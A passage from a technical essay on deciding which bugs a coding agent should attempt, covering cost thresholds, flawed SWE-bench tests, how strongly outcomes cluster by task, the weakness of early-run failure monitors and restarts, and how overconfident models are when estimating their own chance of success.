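The threshold on π is then 0.063 for five attempts and 0.078 for ten. Twenty attempts cost 100, more than the 90 a fix is worth after review, so no bug is worth attempting twenty times.

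In practice π is uncertain, and each failure is evidence that it is low. Suppose π for a bug is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0. The first attempt then has a 25% chance of success. The chance for the next attempt falls to 17% after one failure, 10% after two, and 3% after four, which is below the threshold.

Without a perfect check, someone also has to find the right patch among several. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which presents a framework for scoring agents' work with a language model, took one patch from each of three models for every task in SWE-bench Verified. The models solved 76.1% of tasks on average, and at least one of the three patches was right on 84.4%. The patch the verifier selected was right on 78.2%, so selection captured only about a quarter of the possible gain over the average model.

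These differences matter when choosing what a gate should predict. It could predict whether a single attempt will fix the bug, or whether the bug is fixable, meaning that at least one of, say, 20 attempts succeeds. If π, the probability that one attempt succeeds, is known and attempts are independent, the two targets rank bugs identically because 1 − (1 − π)^20 rises with π. The rankings can differ when π is uncertain.

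| | Chance of a fix in one attempt | Chance of a fix in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Bug A, with π equally likely to be 0.6 or 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Bug B, with π known to be 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.99 |

Bug A is the better choice if the agent gets one attempt, and bug B is better if it gets 20. A bug report might leave π this uncertain if it doesn't show whether the fault is in code the agent can handle.

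Even when bugs rank the same for one attempt as for 20, their probabilities of success are very different. A bug with π = 0.05 has a 64% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. A gate calibrated for the 20-attempt target would therefore score it far above the threshold of 0.29, although a single attempt has an expected loss of 29. The score that Cambronero and colleagues use is meant to approximate the chance of success in one attempt, but when they calculate precision and recall, they count a bug as fixable if any of 20 attempts passes.

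### Wrong patches that pass the tests

The calculations above count only correct fixes as successes, but the hidden tests that determine the recorded outcomes sometimes accept a wrong patch (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false failure).

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured false passes by strengthening the tests of SWE-bench Verified. They used a language model to write tests for code that the original tests had missed. They then had the model write plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading agents. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

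One of their examples is django-10973, the task that the agent above solved only once in ten runs. It asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The password has to be a string, and the original tests tried only strings, so 25 patches that would fail on a numeric password still passed. A strict reviewer would reject these patches, but another might accept them because the request never mentioned numeric passwords. Some of the 19.8% may depend on such judgements.

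An earlier study, *UTBoost* (2025), looked only at tasks whose tests it had already found insufficient. It found that 15.7% of passing patches on those tasks were wrong in SWE-bench Verified and 28.4% in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller subset of the original benchmark.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built in a similar way to SWE-bench. They counted a passing patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something. By this standard, 26.1% of 1,854 passing patches were wrong, and the status of another 37.3% was unclear. Two authors checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, and one agreed on 10 and the other on 12. The true share could therefore be lower than 26.1%, or higher if many of the unclear patches are wrong.

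Carefully written tests can have the same problem. DeepSWE is a newer benchmark with checks written by hand for each task. *Veritas* (2026) reports that on 36 of 106 tasks, the reference fix passed all of these checks even with one block of its changes missing.

False passes do more damage when the prediction target is whether any of many attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent can never fix a bug, but each of its wrong patches has a 5% chance of passing the tests. After 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one patch has passed and the bug counts as fixable. This could help explain why Rondon and colleagues, who allowed 20 attempts per bug, found no correct patch for many bugs that had a passing one.

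Even a correct patch may not be good enough to use. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by agents from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers were inconsistent, approving only 68% of the human patches that their projects had already merged. Even after an adjustment for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the agent patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejections were for poor code quality, so a team that can easily tidy a patch could use more of them than the maintainers would have accepted.

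### Right patches that fail the tests

False failures occur when a test requires a detail that the bug report leaves open, such as the function name get_annotation in OpenAI's example. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, used two language models to find such tests. On tasks with known answers, the models together flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of those without. They also flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-bench Pro. The top 30 agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged Verified tasks and 88% of the others.

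To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests' strict requirements, then retested 2,186 failed patches. Of these, 61% passed. This is an upper bound on the share of correct patches, because wrong ones also pass looser tests. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed.

METR found far fewer false failures. Its maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found valid patches for only one issue. The sample was small and not random. The maintainers also applied a higher standard than a loosened test, since a patch can pass such a test and still be unfit to merge.

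Estimates for SWE-bench Pro also vary. Datacurve, which built DeepSWE as an alternative, estimates that SWE-bench Pro's tests have a false-positive rate of 8% and a false-negative rate of 25%. In OpenAI's audit, human reviewers chose overly weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of tasks, while an automated review did so for 4.1%.

Where these errors fall matters for a gate. Zhang and colleagues ran a small model eight times on each task. They found tests that reject correct fixes on 74% of the tasks it never solved and 20% of those it sometimes solved. Adding the missing requirement to the task description gave the model an average of 2.1 more successes in eight runs. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven. False passes were not concentrated this way and made up 19% to 36% of passing patches at every level of difficulty.

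### How label errors distort a measured curve

If errors were equally likely on every bug, they would flatten the risk-coverage curve. Let α be the share of wrong patches that pass and β the share of right patches that fail. A true selective risk of R then appears as

β + (1 − α − β)R.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the ten-bug gate's risks of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.69 would appear as 0.27, 0.41 and 0.68. The order of the bugs would not change, but the gate would look less useful than it is. These rates are consistent with the audits of false passes. Only 10% of wrong patches pass, but the agent produces so many wrong patches that they would make up about 22% of all passing patches in this example.

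The pattern that Zhang and colleagues found has the opposite effect. If a quarter of passing patches are wrong at every level of difficulty, and we ignore false failures for now, a measured risk of 0.10 means a true risk of 0.325, and a measured risk of 0.69 means 0.77. The error is largest among the bugs that the gate ranks as safest. A statistical guarantee fitted to test results would not correct this error, because it limits only the share of patches that fail the tests.

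False failures that fall mainly on the hardest bugs also make the gate's refusals look more accurate than they were. Suppose two of the six bugs measured at π = 0.05 have a true π of 0.5, but their tests reject most correct fixes. The true risk at full coverage is then 0.60 instead of 0.69. Both bugs are above the cost threshold of 0.29, so the team should attempt them, but a gate fitted to the recorded outcomes would decline them.

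## How far success depends on the bug and how far on the single run

Choosing which bugs to attempt is useful only if bugs differ in π, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If every bug had the same π, outcomes would differ only by chance, and no score available before the run could lower the expected selective risk. If every π were 0 or 1, a good enough score could reduce that risk to zero.

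In an early result, one agent came much closer to always or never solving each task than to having the same chance on every task. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of a GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench Lite. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, with an average of 17.9%, and the agent solved 32.7% of them at least once. If every task had had a 17.9% chance of being solved, six independent runs would have solved about 69% at least once. If the agent had always or never solved each task, the figure would have stayed at 17.9%.

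Later agents also vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested six agents on SWE-bench Verified, running each configuration ten times. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across the 60,000 attempts, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs.

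### The share of variation that belongs to the bug

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how strongly outcomes cluster by bug. With a as the base rate, it is

ICC = Var(π) / (a(1 − a)),

where Var(π) is the variance of π across bugs. The ICC is 0 if all bugs have the same π and 1 if every π is 0 or 1. It also equals the correlation between the outcomes of two independent runs on the same bug. In the ten-bug example from the previous section, with two bugs at 0.9, two at 0.5 and six at 0.05, it is 0.55.

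Real ICCs can be higher. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs in four settings, each combining one language model with one agent framework. The ICCs were 0.71, 0.77, 0.80 and 0.82. In the largest setting, where the ICC was 0.80, about half the runs succeeded, so two runs on the same task would have different outcomes about 10% of the time, compared with 50% for two runs on tasks chosen at random. Some of this clustering may come from the faulty tests described earlier, since an agent fails every run of a task whose tests reject all correct patches.

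Tasks that are hard for one agent also tend to be hard for another. Srinivasan and colleagues compared two frameworks using the same model on the same 7,102 tasks. The tasks' solve rates under the two frameworks had a rank correlation of 0.67, but one framework solved 47.3% on average and the other 33.2%. A score fitted to the stronger framework could therefore rank tasks fairly well for the weaker one but overstate its chance of success by about 14 percentage points on average.

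*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 19 agents that had each attempted SWE-bench Verified once. Of the 500 tasks, 29 were solved by every agent and 55 by none. A perfect gate would have saved the 12.4% of all computing that the agents used on those 55 tasks.

### Pooled and within-task AUROC

AUROC compares pairs of runs, one successful and one failed. Pooled AUROC uses all such pairs, whether the two runs come from the same task or different tasks. Within-task AUROC uses only pairs in which the same agent attempted the same task, so it measures how well a score ranks successful runs above failed ones when the difficulty is fixed.

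Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the difference with the two Django tasks described earlier. One agent solved one task in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten. Suppose a predictor scores every run by its task's solve rate, 0.9 or 0.1, without seeing the run. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs, each with one success and one failure.

| Successful run from | Failed run from | Pairs | Pairs ranked correctly, with ties as half |
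|---|---|---|---|
| Easier task | Harder task | 81 | 81 |
| Easier task | Easier task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Harder task | Harder task | 9 | 4.5 |
| Harder task | Easier task | 1 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 90/100, or 0.90. Within each task it is exactly 0.50, because all ten runs have the same score.

In general,

pooled AUROC = w · (within-task AUROC) + (1 − w) · (cross-task AUROC),

where w is the share of pairs that come from the same task and agent. In the example w is 18%, but it shrinks as a benchmark grows. Doubling the number of tasks roughly doubles the number of same-task pairs and quadruples the total. In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was at most 0.068%, so more than 99.93% of the comparisons crossed tasks or agents. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would add at most 0.0003 to the pooled figure if nothing else changed.

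*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) derives the same formula for mathematical reasoning. When a dataset has only one attempt per problem, w is zero and the pooled figure contains no within-problem comparisons.

A gate acts before the run starts and gives every run of a bug the same score, so its within-task AUROC is always 0.5. This doesn't matter for a gate, because it only has to rank bugs, and pooled AUROC for a single agent measures how well it does that. A monitor that decides whether to stop a run in progress needs a high within-task AUROC, and a high pooled AUROC doesn't show that it has one.

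### What the start of a run reveals

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this on public collections of repeated runs. Their difficulty oracle scores each run by the failure rate of the same agent's other runs on the same task. They compared it with predictors that use the first few turns of a run. A turn is one action by the agent and the response to it.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Pooled AUROC of the difficulty oracle | Within-task AUROC from the start of a run |
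|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent with three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 0.945 | 0.517 after two turns, 0.543 after five |
| OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder | 67,074 | 6,306 | 0.974 | 0.494 to 0.501 over two to twenty turns |
| OpenClaw with 17 models, partly on tasks other than coding | 6,834 | 134 | 0.985 (median across models) | 0.498 to 0.542 |

The oracle shows how well a gate could do if it knew the agent's earlier results on each task. It can't score a new bug, which has no earlier runs. Its pooled AUROC on the Llama-3 runs also reflects differences between the three models, which a gate for one agent could not use.

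Published monitors did no better early in a run. The researchers rebuilt one, Automata, and closely matched its published pooled AUROC on complete runs (0.806 against 0.799), but its within-task AUROC after one turn was 0.507. Another, EarlyEval, had a within-task AUROC of 0.49 to 0.52 after one step on the Qwen3-Coder runs. Even at the end of the run, its within-task AUROC was below 0.58, while its pooled AUROC reached 0.77.

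Srinivasan and colleagues found the same weakness at 20,000 tokens, when nearly all runs were still active. In their main collection, 88% of active runs had already executed a test command. They tried counts of the agent's actions, models trained only on differences between runs of the same task, and a fine-tuned language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Within-task AUROC was close to 0.50 for all of them. The fine-tuned model's 95% interval was 0.48 to 0.51, so any signal it could detect is probably too weak to be useful. Success was no more predictable on easy tasks than on hard ones.

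The two studies are not independent, because they have an author in common and use the same 67,074 Qwen3-Coder runs. But they also agree on data that they do not share.

Predictions improve later in a run. On the Llama-3 data, within-task AUROC reached 0.60 after ten turns and 0.65 after twenty. On the Qwen3-Coder data, Srinivasan and colleagues measured 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. A monitor that waits for better evidence therefore has less computation left to save.

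The early signal may be weak partly because agents often make their first edit late and get the fix right on that edit. In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) tested the code after every step of an agent's work. Among runs that ever reached a correct patch, the first edit to the source code was already correct in 38% to 82%, depending on the model and benchmark. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on SWE-bench Verified, the median first edit came at step 30, while successful runs ended at a median of step 48. A monitor that runs before the first edit has no patch to evaluate. In Srinivasan and colleagues' main collection, only 33% of active runs had a detected edit by 20,000 tokens.

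Stronger agents may also fail less predictably. Across the 17 models in the OpenClaw collection, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC for predicting its failures. The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause.

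### Run length and hidden states

Run length can appear to predict failure when it actually reflects task difficulty. For each of the 19 agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção studied, failed runs were 14% to 112% longer than successful ones, but the agents also took longer on harder tasks. When the researchers compared different agents on the same task, the successful ones took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6. However, the agents that work longer may simply be better, which would confound this comparison. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues held both the task and the agent fixed and predicted the outcome from only the length of the run so far. Over the first ten turns, the within-task AUROC was about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

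A monitor might do better with access to the model's internal state. A hidden-state probe is a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes internally at some point in its work. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, trained probes to detect whether the code at a given step passed the benchmark's tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. Probes that predicted the results of future edits remained above chance up to about 25 steps ahead.

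Those figures pool many tasks, so they could partly reflect task difficulty. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used the same collection, which has ten runs by each of two models on 500 tasks. They trained probes to predict the final outcome from the first ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, where 0.5 is chance. For the second model, the data ruled out values of about 0.554 or higher, but not a weak signal of 0.53. When runs from all tasks were pooled, three simple measures of length beat the best probe.

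Bulut found the same split in mathematical reasoning, using 128 problems with 256 attempts each. A probe applied after four tokens had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures to compare, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. A probe trained to separate attempts at the same problem reached 0.556 after 32 tokens, so the early states contained a little information about the attempt. Most of that information came from three problems on which failures were rare.

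### What choosing the right bugs is worth

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to compare the value of choosing tasks with that of stopping runs. At each step, a policy picks a task, draws one of that task's recorded runs at random and subtracts the run's token count from the budget. If the run succeeded, the policy counts the task as solved and doesn't pick it again.

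With a budget of 2 million tokens and 500 tasks, the results for one agent, which used Qwen3.6-35B, were as follows.

| Policy | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Take the tasks in turn (round-robin) | 53.0 |
| Start from another agent's results and update after each attempt | 162.0 |
| Use a fixed ranking based on another agent's results | 166.6 |
| Know the agent's true success rate on every task (oracle) | 172.9 |

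Choosing which tasks to attempt tripled the number solved, and the adaptive policy achieved 94% of the oracle's result. The budget was very tight, averaging 4,000 tokens per task, and the advantage of choosing is largest when most tasks can't be attempted.

These replays give the policies information that a team would not have for new bugs. All except round-robin use the average number of tokens the agent spends on each task, and they favour tasks with a high success rate per token. Some of the gain therefore comes from picking tasks that need few tokens, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the gain due to predicting success. The success rates come from a related agent that had already attempted the same 500 tasks ten times each, and such borrowed rates do not always help. The policies also receive the actual hidden-test result for each patch. The replays therefore show how much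 a good gate would help, but not whether anyone can build one from a bug report.

Stopping unpromising runs was worth much less. On 250 held-out tasks, the researchers added a monitor that could stop a run after five turns. The average number of tasks solved fell by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but none of these drops was statistically significant. Without task selection, the monitor did no better than round-robin.

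They then simulated monitors of different quality to find how good one must be before stopping runs helps. The required within-task AUROC was about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens and about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors they had tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. On the Qwen3-Coder collection, even a perfect monitor gave no benefit at budgets from 2 to 10 million tokens. These thresholds are specific to the replays, but a small improvement in monitoring would not close the gap.

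### Restarting a run

A team could also stop a run and start again on the same bug. If nobody can tell a good run of that bug from a bad one, a fresh run has no better chance of success than the current one, and the team has to repeat the work already done. Restarting only makes sense if something about the current run shows that it is worse than a typical new one.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarts by replaying recorded runs. At 20,000 tokens, one policy stopped the half of active runs with the lowest predicted chance of success, and another stopped a random half. Both policies replaced each stopped run with a new one started from scratch, and the stopped run and its replacement could together use at most 75,000 tokens.

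| Setting | Solved without stopping | Solved with random restarts | Solved with score-based restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 42.0% | 41.5% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 18.7% | 20.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 36.4% | 35.8% |

Letting the run continue was best in every setting, and it also used fewer tokens on average. The comparison covered 224 combinations of token limit and share of runs stopped. In 216 of them, continuing either solved more bugs without using more tokens or solved as many with fewer. Seven were exact ties. In the remaining one, restarting raised the share of bugs solved by less than 0.01 percentage points and used more tokens.

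Score-based restarts beat random ones in two settings, by up to 1.98 percentage points, even though the score can't distinguish between runs of the same task. The researchers split the difference into a part due to which tasks the policy stopped and a part due to which runs it stopped within a task. In the setting with the largest gain, the first part was 1.75 points and the second 0.24. The score mostly directed restarts away from tasks that the agent was about to solve anyway. A gate could use the same kind of information before the agent generates its first 20,000 tokens.

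### A monitor that does save tokens

*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results from stopping runs. Its system, FailFast-RestartSmart, uses a small language model to read the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. Runs can have up to 100 steps, and the system raises no alarm in the first 20. A threshold controls the false-positive rate, the share of successful runs that the system stops by mistake.

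At a target false-positive rate of 5%, the monitor saved 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens across four agents on SWE-bench Verified. For the agent with the largest saving, which used Qwen3.6-27B, it stopped 67 of 500 runs. About 51 of those would have failed and 16 would have succeeded, so using the monitor would lower the solve rate by about three percentage points.

The second part of the system restarts the stopped runs and offers each new run the earlier code changes, which it can inspect, apply or ignore. With a false-positive rate of 25%, this raised the same agent's solve rate from 66.6% to 71.8%. Restarting from scratch after the same alarms raised it only to 66.8%. The reported rates imply the following counts for the 194 stopped runs.

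| | Restart from scratch | Restart with earlier edits available |
|---|---|---|
| Successes lost, of about 80 | 22 | 7 |
| Failures recovered, of about 114 | 23 | 33 |
| Net gain in 500 runs | 1 | 26 |
| Extra tokens | 18.2% | 43.8% |

In the first column, restarting from scratch cost more and solved almost no additional bugs, which agrees with Srinivasan and colleagues. After restarting, the agent fixed about 72% of the bugs it would have fixed anyway but only 20% of those it would have missed, which is further evidence that outcomes depend on the bug. The improvement in the second column came from keeping the earlier work. Stopping runs at random but keeping their edits would show how much of the improvement also depends on the monitor's predictions.

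The token savings are harder to reconcile with the near-chance results above. Part of the explanation is that this monitor makes its predictions later, when more of the run is visible. Wang and colleagues also trained it to predict how many of the target tests the unfinished code would pass, whereas the version that Srinivasan and colleagues adapted was trained only on final outcomes. But the extra training had a modest effect. In a comparison on a smaller model's runs, it raised the share of failures caught from 35.5% to 41.7% at a 5% false-positive rate and made little difference at higher rates.

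A third explanation is that the token savings are pooled across tasks. A monitor can save tokens by stopping runs on hard tasks, even if it can't tell which run of a task will fail. Wang and colleagues trained partly on pairs of runs from the same task, but their main measures combine runs from all tasks. When they removed the recent steps from the monitor's input, it still caught 44.9% of failures at a 15% false-positive rate, compared with 58.1% for the full version, so most of its detection did not require those steps. Within-task AUROC at the moment of each alarm would show how much the recent steps reveal about the run and how much about the task.

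An agent could also save tokens by stopping once it has a correct patch. In Cim and colleagues' main experiments, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps in successful runs came after the first correct patch, mostly to check the work. In 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and submitted a wrong one. Stopping earlier would avoid both the extra steps and these failures, but the agent or its monitor would have to recognise a correct patch without seeing the hidden tests.

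## The agent's own estimate of its chance of success

The easiest way to score a bug before the agent starts work is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed, since this requires no training data or separate predictor.

### Ways of asking

The simplest way to get an agent's estimate is to ask it for a percentage. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models a programming problem, told them not to solve it, and asked how likely a single attempt was to be correct. They warned the models in the prompt that failing after predicting success would be very costly.

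Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) note in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* that models asked for a percentage often give one of a few values, such as 80% or 90%. Many bugs then get the same score.

A team can avoid these ties by asking a yes-or-no question and reading the probability the model assigns to "yes" as its next token. This gives a finer scale, but the team needs access to token probabilities. Google's gate uses this kind of score.

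An agent can also explore the repository before estimating its chance of success, though this takes more compute. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave an agent the bug report and read-only access to the repository. It could search files and inspect the version history but could not edit or run code, because a partial solution might have influenced its estimate.

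### Estimates before, during and after a run

Kaddour and colleagues had three models attempt 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks. For each task, another agent using the same model estimated the chance of success. One estimate came before the run, after the read-only exploration, and others came when 25%, 50% and 75% of the run's steps were complete. After the run, an agent reviewed the finished patch, again without running any code. A separate review used an adversarial prompt, with instructions to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

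| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate with the adversarial prompt | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the run | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC with the adversarial prompt | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

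All three models greatly overestimated their chances. Faulty tests probably explain only a small part of this. If 8% of wrong patches pass and 25% of right ones fail, as Datacurve's estimates for SWE-bench Pro suggest, GPT's true success rate would be about 40%, still far below its own estimate of 70%.

The estimates made before the run ranked the tasks only slightly better than chance, and the sample is too small to be sure they beat chance at all. The 95% interval for AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT and 0.49 to 0.78 for Claude. Gemini's estimates averaged 99%, so they barely distinguished one task from another. Asking all three models would not have helped much, because their estimates fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

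Reviewing the finished patch lowered AUROC for every model, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one example, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the run because the fix depended on the exact name of a browser setting. The agent that reviewed the patch estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

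Barkan and colleagues found a different pattern when they asked ten models to estimate their chance of success on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, after every tool call and again after submission. For four of the ten, the final estimate ranked tasks significantly better than the one after the first call. The difference may be because these models were assessing their own work and had the results of any tests they had run, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could only read the code.

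The agents' estimates fell during the run but did not become much better at distinguishing successful runs from failed ones. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%, and the drop was slightly larger on runs that succeeded than on runs that failed. GPT's average fell from 67% to 47%, while its AUROC stayed between 0.51 and 0.53. Gemini was the exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64.

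### Correcting the probabilities without improving the ranking

The adversarial prompt reduced overconfidence in all three models. Kaddour and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups cases by stated probability and averages the gap between the stated and observed success rates. Switching from the ordinary review to the adversarial prompt cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

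The prompt lowered GPT's estimates almost equally for successful and failed patches, by an average of 11 and 12 points, so it did not improve the ranking. Claude's estimates fell by 8 points for successful patches and 16 for failed ones, and Gemini's fell by 5 and 18. The larger drops for failed patches suggest that the prompt helped those two models find some real faults, but the difference between successful and failed patches was not statistically significant for either model.

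If the only problem is that estimates are too high, a team can correct them with arithmetic. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which converts a score s into a probability

1 / (1 + e^−(as + b)),

where the numbers a and b are chosen to fit recorded outcomes. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, this cut the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial prompt. As long as a is positive, the formula preserves the order of the cases, so the AUROC stays at 0.58. The comparison covers only these 100 tasks and doesn't show whether the same a and b would work on another codebase.

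An ECE of 0.01 also doesn't show that a model can tell likely successes from likely failures, because always forecasting 35%, the actual success rate, would give an ECE of zero. The Brier score is a more demanding test because it also measures how well the forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. For each model, always forecasting its overall success rate gives a better Brier score than any of the model's own estimates.

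| Brier score | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the run | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Estimate after the run | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Estimate with the adversarial prompt | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Constant forecast at the success rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter coding model on interactive tasks and also found that a better-calibrated score can be worse at ranking successes above failures. On database queries, a score based on calibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.018 but an AUROC of only 0.62. A predictor that used the model's internal states had a worse ECE, 0.055, but a much better AUROC, 0.84. Both used information from the run, so neither could be used to decide whether to start it.

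### What an AUROC of 0.62 is worth

AUROC alone does not determine a risk-coverage curve, so we need an assumption about the scores. Suppose they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred at 0 for bugs the agent fails to fix and at d for bugs it fixes. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.62 gives d = 0.43, so the two distributions overlap heavily. With a base rate of 30% and a threshold t,

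coverage = 0.3 · Φ(d − t) + 0.7 · Φ(−t)

selective risk = 0.7 · Φ(−t) / coverage.

| Coverage | Selective risk with AUROC 0.62 | Selective risk with AUROC 0.80 | Selective risk with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 23% | 0% |
| 25% | 58% | 37% | 0% |
| 50% | 63% | 52% | 40% |
| 75% | 66% | 62% | 60% |
| 100% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A team that can review 50 patches from a backlog of 200 bugs would get about 15 fixes by choosing at random, 21 by using the agent's estimates if their AUROC is 0.62, and 32 if it is 0.80. The six extra fixes at 0.62 are worth having because the team only has to ask the agent for its estimate, but most attempts would still fail, and no practical threshold would bring the selective risk down to 20%.

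The financial value can be larger than it looks on the curve. In the earlier cost example, where a fix is worth 100 and the threshold is 0.29, an average bug with a 30% chance of success is barely worth attempting. Attempting all 200 bugs has an expected gain of 200, while the best gate with an AUROC of 0.62 accepts about half of them and has an expected gain of about 960.

To achieve that gain, the team needs the right threshold. The uncalibrated estimates average 64% to 99%, and most exceed the cost threshold of 29%, so a team that used them directly would accept nearly every bug and gain little. After calibration, the middle 80% of bugs would have probabilities between about 19% and 42%. The team could then apply its cost threshold directly, but a rule that required a 70% chance of success would decline almost every bug.

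Real estimates may perform worse than this calculation suggests. It assumes normal distributions, which have no ties, but a model that gives a third of the backlog a 90% chance of success can't identify the best 10%. The interval for GPT's AUROC also extends down to 0.50, where the gate would not help.

### Experience of failure

Barkan and colleagues found overconfidence beyond the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested. They asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark, with hidden reasoning turned off so that a model could not solve the task before predicting. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, although the Claude models showed an improving trend.

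A second experiment tested whether failure would make the models more cautious. Each model received nine contracts in turn, each for one Python task. For each contract, it stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The outcomes of accepted contracts stayed in the model's context, and the prompt included an instruction to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. The model could solve half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn $0.50 per contract.

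Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and kept earning about zero. Across the models, most of the improvement came from accepting fewer contracts rather than from ranking them better. Expected profit here is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks accepted and the share of unsolvable tasks accepted. A model that accepts everything gets no benefit from its ranking, so a stricter threshold can raise profit even if AUROC stays the same.

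These tasks may have been easier to rank than the bugs in a typical backlog. Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that all the original models solved and 193 that all of them failed, leaving out those that only some models solved.

The models' decisions were roughly consistent with their stated probabilities of success. Barkan and colleagues fitted a probability cutoff for each level of accumulated profit, and these cutoffs correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. When gains and losses are equal, a risk-neutral contractor would accept any job with more than a 50% chance of success. The models behaved as if they were risk-averse and used higher cutoffs, which offset some of their overconfidence. Their choices were still poor because their probability estimates were too high.

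This is weaker evidence of rationality than it may appear. Each model stated its probability and its decision in the same short reply, which makes consistency easy. The researchers also calculated a utility function u(w), the value each model seemed to place on a profit of w, and found that it always rose with profit. But if p is the cutoff at profit w, their method implies

u(w + 1) − u(w) = [(1 − p) / p] · [u(w) − u(w − 1)].

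Any cutoff between 0 and 1 therefore produces a rising function, so this second test could not have failed.

### Newer models

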